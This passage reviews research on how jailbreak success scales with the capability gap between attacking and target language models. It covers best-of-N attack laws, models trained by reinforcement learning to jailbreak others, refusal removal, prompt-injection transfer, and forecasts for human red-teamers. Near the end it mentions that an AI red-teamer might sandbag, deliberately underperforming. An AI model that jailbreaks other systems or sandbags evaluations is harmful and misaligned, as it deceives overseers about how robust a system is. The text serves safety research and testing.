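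Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge using one test score for two different abilities. They considered giving all targets the same safety tuning but rejected this as too expensive and too far from real practice. Fitting each target separately lets $b$ account for differences in tuning. As a result, nobody can predict the success rate on a new model from its MMLU-Pro score alone unless they first attack it or assume that it resembles an earlier family.

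*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five frontier models and measured how much accuracy each model lost when jailbroken. On four of five benchmarks, more capable models lost less. A stronger target may therefore be jailbroken less often but give better answers when it is, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean less danger.

### More attempts and more computation

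The capability gap is separate from the effort an attacker spends. Panfilov and colleagues fix the number of attempts and vary the models, while another line of work fixes the models and varies the attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that success after $N$ attempts roughly follows a power law,

$$-\ln(\mathrm{ASR}) = a N^{-c},$$

with constants $a$ and $c$ that depend on the target, so that results from a small number of attempts can predict those from ten times as many.

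The success rate grows slowly with more attempts because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that half the requests succeed in 10% of attempts and the other half in 0.1%. After 25 attempts per request, about 48% of requests have succeeded at least once. After 250, the figure is only 61%, because all the easy requests have succeeded but only about 22% of the hard ones have.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a more general form from the same idea. For a large number of attempts $k$, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is approximately

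$$1 - \mathrm{ASR}_k \approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}.$$

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the share shrinks slowly. If an attack has a real chance of succeeding on each try against even the safest request, $\mu$ is positive and the share soon falls exponentially. In the experiments, appending an attack string produced the exponential decline on Llama 3.2 3B, while the decline on a stronger GPT model stayed close to the slow pattern.

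*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes both patterns. In its data, the exponent rises from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, rather than staying constant. An exponential regime appears at around a thousand attempts, but the paper attributes it to the limited number of test requests. Once only the hardest request remains unbroken, the curve follows the odds of breaking that request, and a larger test set would delay the exponential regime.

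The success rates in the capability study are for attackers limited to 25 attempts. An attacker who made more attempts could succeed more often at the same capability gap.

Attack success also depends on how much computation each side uses. Howe and colleagues compared an attacker who runs more search steps with a defender who does more adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it. If both sides double their computation, the attack succeeds more often. The attacker's advantage shrinks as models grow, and Howe and colleagues think the defender could eventually gain the advantage.

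### Other studies of models attacking models

Hagendorff and colleagues gave four reasoning models the same instructions and let each try to jailbreak nine targets in ten-turn conversations, using 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 got an answer with the highest harm grade from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or lost track of its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak, and MMLU-Pro doesn't measure either kind of failure.

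As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering. It obtained the worst grade in only four of 900 replies. They conclude that reasoning is essential to these attacks, although they tested only one non-reasoning model, on a subset of the requests.

The targets differed just as widely in how well they resisted attacks. Claude 4 Sonnet gave answers graded most harmful on 3% of requests, and DeepSeek-V3 did so on 90%. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had similar rates, at 33% and 34%. *ACEA* (2026), an arena that pits attacking models against defended ones, found that the target's own safety training had a similarly large effect. With the same attacker and defence, no attacks succeeded against one target, while 21 of 30 rounds succeeded against another.

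Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, come closest to an independent test of the gap's effect. They ran more than 6,000 conversations between models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters and compared the harm with the ratio of attacker size to target size. The correlation was 0.51, so relative size accounts for about a quarter of the variation in harm. The attacker's refusal rate predicted harm much better, with a correlation of −0.93. This supports Panfilov and colleagues' decision to remove refusals before comparing attackers. It also means that their curve describes attackers whose safety tuning has been removed, and would overestimate how well an unmodified model attacks.

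Training a model specifically to attack is a more serious problem, because it can improve jailbreaking without a matching rise in general knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework might miss such an improvement, but they argue that attackers trained against one target often transfer poorly to newer targets.

Results from 2026 weaken that reply. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. The model's success rate against GPT-4.1 with a single message rose from near zero to 71–79%. Models that had only had their refusals removed attacked poorly, so the training must have taught more than willingness to attack. Another trained attacker, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded on 82–93% of requests against three targets not used in its training.

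*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports similar transfer for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A 4-billion-parameter attacker trained against one frontier model had some success against all six others tested. Prompt injection is a different task from jailbreaking, but in both cases a small trained model was effective against much more capable ones, so the MMLU-Pro gap can be a very poor predictor of attack success when the attacker has been trained.

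Newer targets may still be harder for any one attacker. In *GPT-Red* (2026), attacks by a model that OpenAI trained for red-teaming succeed up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. The later models are more capable, but OpenAI has also improved their defences, so this comparison can't separate the two causes either.

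## Whether human red-teamers will lose their effectiveness

Developers use what human red-teamers find to improve a model's refusals. Panfilov and colleagues expect human red-teaming to become less productive. If success depends on the capability gap, an attacker whose ability stays fixed will do worse against each stronger model. They write in their abstract that human attackers "may become ineffective", but in a figure caption in the first version they call the decline inevitable.

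The forecast rests on four premises:

1. An attacker's success depends on the capability gap.
2. A fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 represents a human red-teamer.
3. LLM-based attacks resemble what human red-teamers do.
4. The curve fitted to existing models also holds for stronger ones.

If all four premises are true, human red-teamers will succeed less often as models approach and pass a score of 0.898. The fits described above support the first premise well for some targets but poorly for the most capable ones. The other three premises extend the argument from models to people, but no people took part in the experiments.

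### The score given to a human

Panfilov and colleagues present 0.898 as an assumption. It matches an estimate for MMLU, the older and easier test from which MMLU-Pro was developed. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) estimated that experts would score about 89.8% on MMLU. They used the 95th-percentile score of people who took the exams that supplied the questions, and made an "educated guess" where they had no such figure. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%.

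Experts would probably score lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, raised the number of answer options from four to ten and added harder questions, and models' scores dropped by 16 to 33 percentage points. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.4% to 72.6%. If experts lost as much as GPT-4o did, they would score about 75%. They could well lose less, because Wang, Ma and colleagues discarded questions that most of eight models had answered correctly, which selects for questions that are hard for models but not always for people.

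The estimate combines a strong medical candidate's result in medicine with a strong law candidate's result in law, and so on through 57 subjects, so it is closer to the score of a large panel of specialists than to that of any one person. A single red-teamer would score far lower and may still be very good at jailbreaking.

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62, so under this assumption a human, at 0.898, would be ahead of it by 1.69 on the logit scale. With the forecast's slope of 1.73, the human's odds of success should be about 18 times as high, so a person should break 82% of requests where the best attacking model broke 20%. Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence of a smaller advantage. Kritz and colleagues (2025) found that the most capable attacking models performed about as well as experienced human red-teamers. Those models were not in the Tübingen experiment, so both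 results could be right, but how well a person attacks compared with a model is a better guide to their attacking ability than an exam score.

Researchers could avoid the exam by having people attack the same targets under the same rules and reading their effective score off the fitted curve. If people succeeded on half of the requests against Llama 3.1 8B, they would match an attacking model that scores 0.48 on that target's curve.

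### Two readings of the formula

For the forecast, Panfilov and colleagues use one line with the median slope and position of the lines for individual targets. They leave out Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B, which the method fits badly. In the ICLR version of *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, the parameters are $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. The appendix defines $b$ as an intercept, as in the formula for single targets, $k\,\delta + b$. But $b$ could also be the curve's midpoint, meaning the gap at which half of the requests succeed:

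$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,(\delta - b).$$

The choice changes the forecast considerably. The table gives the success rate that each formula predicts for a human at 0.898.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | If $b$ is the intercept | If $b$ is the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% | 94% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% | 80% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% | 51% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% | 6% |

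Human red-teamers' success rate falls below 50% once a target scores about 0.85 if $b$ is the intercept, or about 0.95 if $b$ is the midpoint.

The midpoint reading fits the published results better. Most of the intercepts for individual targets are positive, so their median should not be −0.79. Six of the eight targets listed earlier belong to the group used for the forecast, and their midpoints ($-b/k$) have a median of −0.82, close to the published parameter.

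A comparison of the paper's two versions also supports the midpoint reading. The first version of *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* gave $k = 1.5$ and $b = -0.7$. The ICLR version added two attacks, which can only raise a pair's success rate because only the best result counts. Between the two versions, predicted success at equal capability rose from 74% to 80% on the midpoint reading but fell from 33% to 31% on the intercept reading. The set of targets also changed slightly, so the comparison does not prove the midpoint reading.

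The released code doesn't resolve the matter. The instructions published with the code for *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* cover how to remove refusals, run the attacks and score the models on benchmarks, but include no reference to a script for fitting the curves or making the forecast.

The predicted success rate depends about as much on the assumed human score as on how $b$ is interpreted. If the human scores 0.75 instead of 0.898, the midpoint formula predicts 14% success against a target that scores 0.95, down from 51%.

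The median also hides how much targets differ. Panfilov and colleagues used it because they could not tell whether future developers would protect their models as heavily as Llama 3 or as lightly as Qwen2.5. For the same human and the same gap of −0.77, the individual fits give 18% for a model protected like Llama 3.1 8B, 35% for one like Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49% for one like o3 and 77% for one like Qwen2.5 32B. The direction of the forecast is the same for each target, but when human testing stops being useful could vary by several model generations.

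### Whether models attack as people do

In the study, the attacking model's instructions contain examples that people selected, so some of its apparent skill comes from people.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* concedes that these methods do not cover everything a human red-teamer might try. People are "lifelong learners" who carry an exploit found on one harmful request over to the next, while each attack in the experiment started afresh on every request. Panfilov and colleagues reply that AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack, already accumulates strategies, and that Havaei and colleagues (2025) compared it directly with TAP, which doesn't, and found TAP more effective. This answers the objection only in part, because it is evidence about how well one program learns from experience, and people may learn much better.

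Learning across requests could make a large difference even to a weak attacker. Suppose a red-teamer has a 10% chance of breaking each of 50 requests. If the requests are independent, about five succeed, for an ASR of 10%. But the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%, and if the red-teamer learns from that success an approach that works on half of the remaining requests, the ASR ends up above 50%.

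Attackers also share what they find. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a working jailbreak, somebody will almost certainly find one, and everyone else can copy it. In practice the chances aren't independent, because people tend to try similar things, but the forecast models a single attacker with a fixed score and so leaves out sharing. Panfilov and colleagues note that some strategies found by people do not arise naturally in automated attacks and transfer well between models. They also cite a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*.

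Automated methods have their own advantages. Token searches, for example, produce unnatural text that people rarely come up with. But a human red-teamer can use those methods too. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that let one operator run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The operator gave the goals in plain language, and the agent chose the attacks, ran them and graded the results. The number of attacks doesn't measure how many worked, but the example shows why it is becoming hard to assign human red-teamers a fixed capability, since a person using an agent becomes more capable as the agent improves.

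The forecast could still keep its general shape if people are better attackers than PAIR or Crescendo. When Panfilov and colleagues fitted each attack separately, the stronger one had almost the same slope but kept working at a wider capability gap. For example, moving the midpoint from −0.79 to −1.79 would raise the target score at which human attackers' success rate falls to 50% from about 0.95 to 0.98. Better human methods would then delay the decline but not prevent it, unless people kept inventing them as fast as models improved.

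Direct evidence on how human success changes with capability would be more useful than any of these adjustments. Howe and colleagues point to a 2022 human red-teaming study, but it covered only three model sizes, which is too few to establish the shape of a curve, and models then were much weaker than the ones the forecast concerns.

### Extending the curve to stronger models

Models have already reached the MMLU-Pro score that the forecast assigns to humans. The model-comparison site Price Per Token (2026) listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 89.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 89.5% on 3 April. The decline in human red-teamers' effectiveness should therefore have begun. Depending on how $b$ is interpreted, a person with 25 attempts per request should succeed on either 31% or 80% of requests against a model at that level.

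The curve will be hard to follow much further, because MMLU-Pro scores are already close to the maximum, where the logit scale magnifies small differences. Wang and colleagues, who built the test, found that rewording the prompt changes a model's score by about two percentage points. If a target scores 0.94 with one wording and 0.96 with another, the midpoint formula predicts human success rates of 59% and 41%. Artificial Analysis, the evaluation company behind *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists MMLU-Pro among its legacy tests, so future models may not have comparable scores. A forecast for those models would need a harder test and new fits.

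The forecast also assumes that a given capability gap has the same effect at every level. A gap of −0.77 separates a human at 0.898 from a target at 0.95, but it also separates an attacker at 0.43 from a target at 0.62. The experiment includes many gaps of this size, but none with an attacker close to 0.898. It remains an open empirical question whether two very capable opponents behave like two mediocre ones with the same gap.

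Safeguards complicate the prediction further. Many deployed systems supplement the target's own training with classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful requests or answers. Suppose people succeed on 51% of requests against a model scoring 0.95, as the midpoint formula predicts, and a classifier blocks nine in ten of the answers that would have counted as successes. The success rate would drop to about 5%. By the same formula, a model without a classifier would have to score 0.99 to lower the rate that far. Attackers would adapt to the classifier, so its real effect would be smaller, but a fall in human success against a new product would still not be enough to confirm the forecast. To separate the effects of capability and the classifier, testers would have to attack the same model with and without its classifier, and attack models of different capability behind the same classifier.

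Panfilov and colleagues cite *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, as an example of the view that AI systems will become impossible to jailbreak. They note that it offers no empirical evidence for this, but they see two trends that make human-like attacks less likely to succeed: developers are building stronger safety mechanisms, and more capable models are better at following safety guidelines and reasoning about what a user intends.

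Their curve supports the claim in *AI 2027* much less than it supports the narrower one about people. The curve approaches zero but never reaches it, and it depends only on the gap between attacker and target. An attacking model as capable as its target has a gap of zero whether both score 0.60 or 0.99, so its predicted success stays the same as both improve. The formula therefore implies that as long as attackers can obtain models close to the frontier, jailbreaks will continue unless safeguards improve, with AI systems carrying out more of them.

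### What developers should test

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that safety tuning is worth the expense and that automated red-teaming will have to take over much of the work as manual testing gets harder. They warn, however, that an AI red-teamer might sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability. Developers could then think the target is robust when the attack was poor, and human testers who can no longer break the target themselves would have little way of noticing.

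They also want developers to measure how well a new model attacks other models before releasing it. The test has to use a version with its refusals removed, as the study did. This matters most for open models, whose users can remove the refusals themselves. Panfilov and colleagues removed them with only about 1,500 training examples. The trained attackers described in the previous section suggest that developers should also test what a model can do after someone has trained it specifically to jailbreak other models.

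Finally, Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears, because a better attacker can make a system easier to break even if the system hasn't changed. They don't set a threshold for "substantially".

By that standard, anything last tested against the study's attackers is overdue for retesting. The model card for Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B*, an open model from 2026, lists MMLU-Pro scores of 86.2% for that model and 85.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 62% for the study's strongest attacker. Part of the difference comes from the method of testing. The study scored its attackers without step-by-step reasoning, and allowing such reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points in tests by Wang and colleagues. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted line predicts a 69% success rate for the study's strongest attacker and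 94% for an attacker that scores 86% on MMLU-Pro. If that 86% is reduced by 19 points, the predicted success rate is still about 75%.
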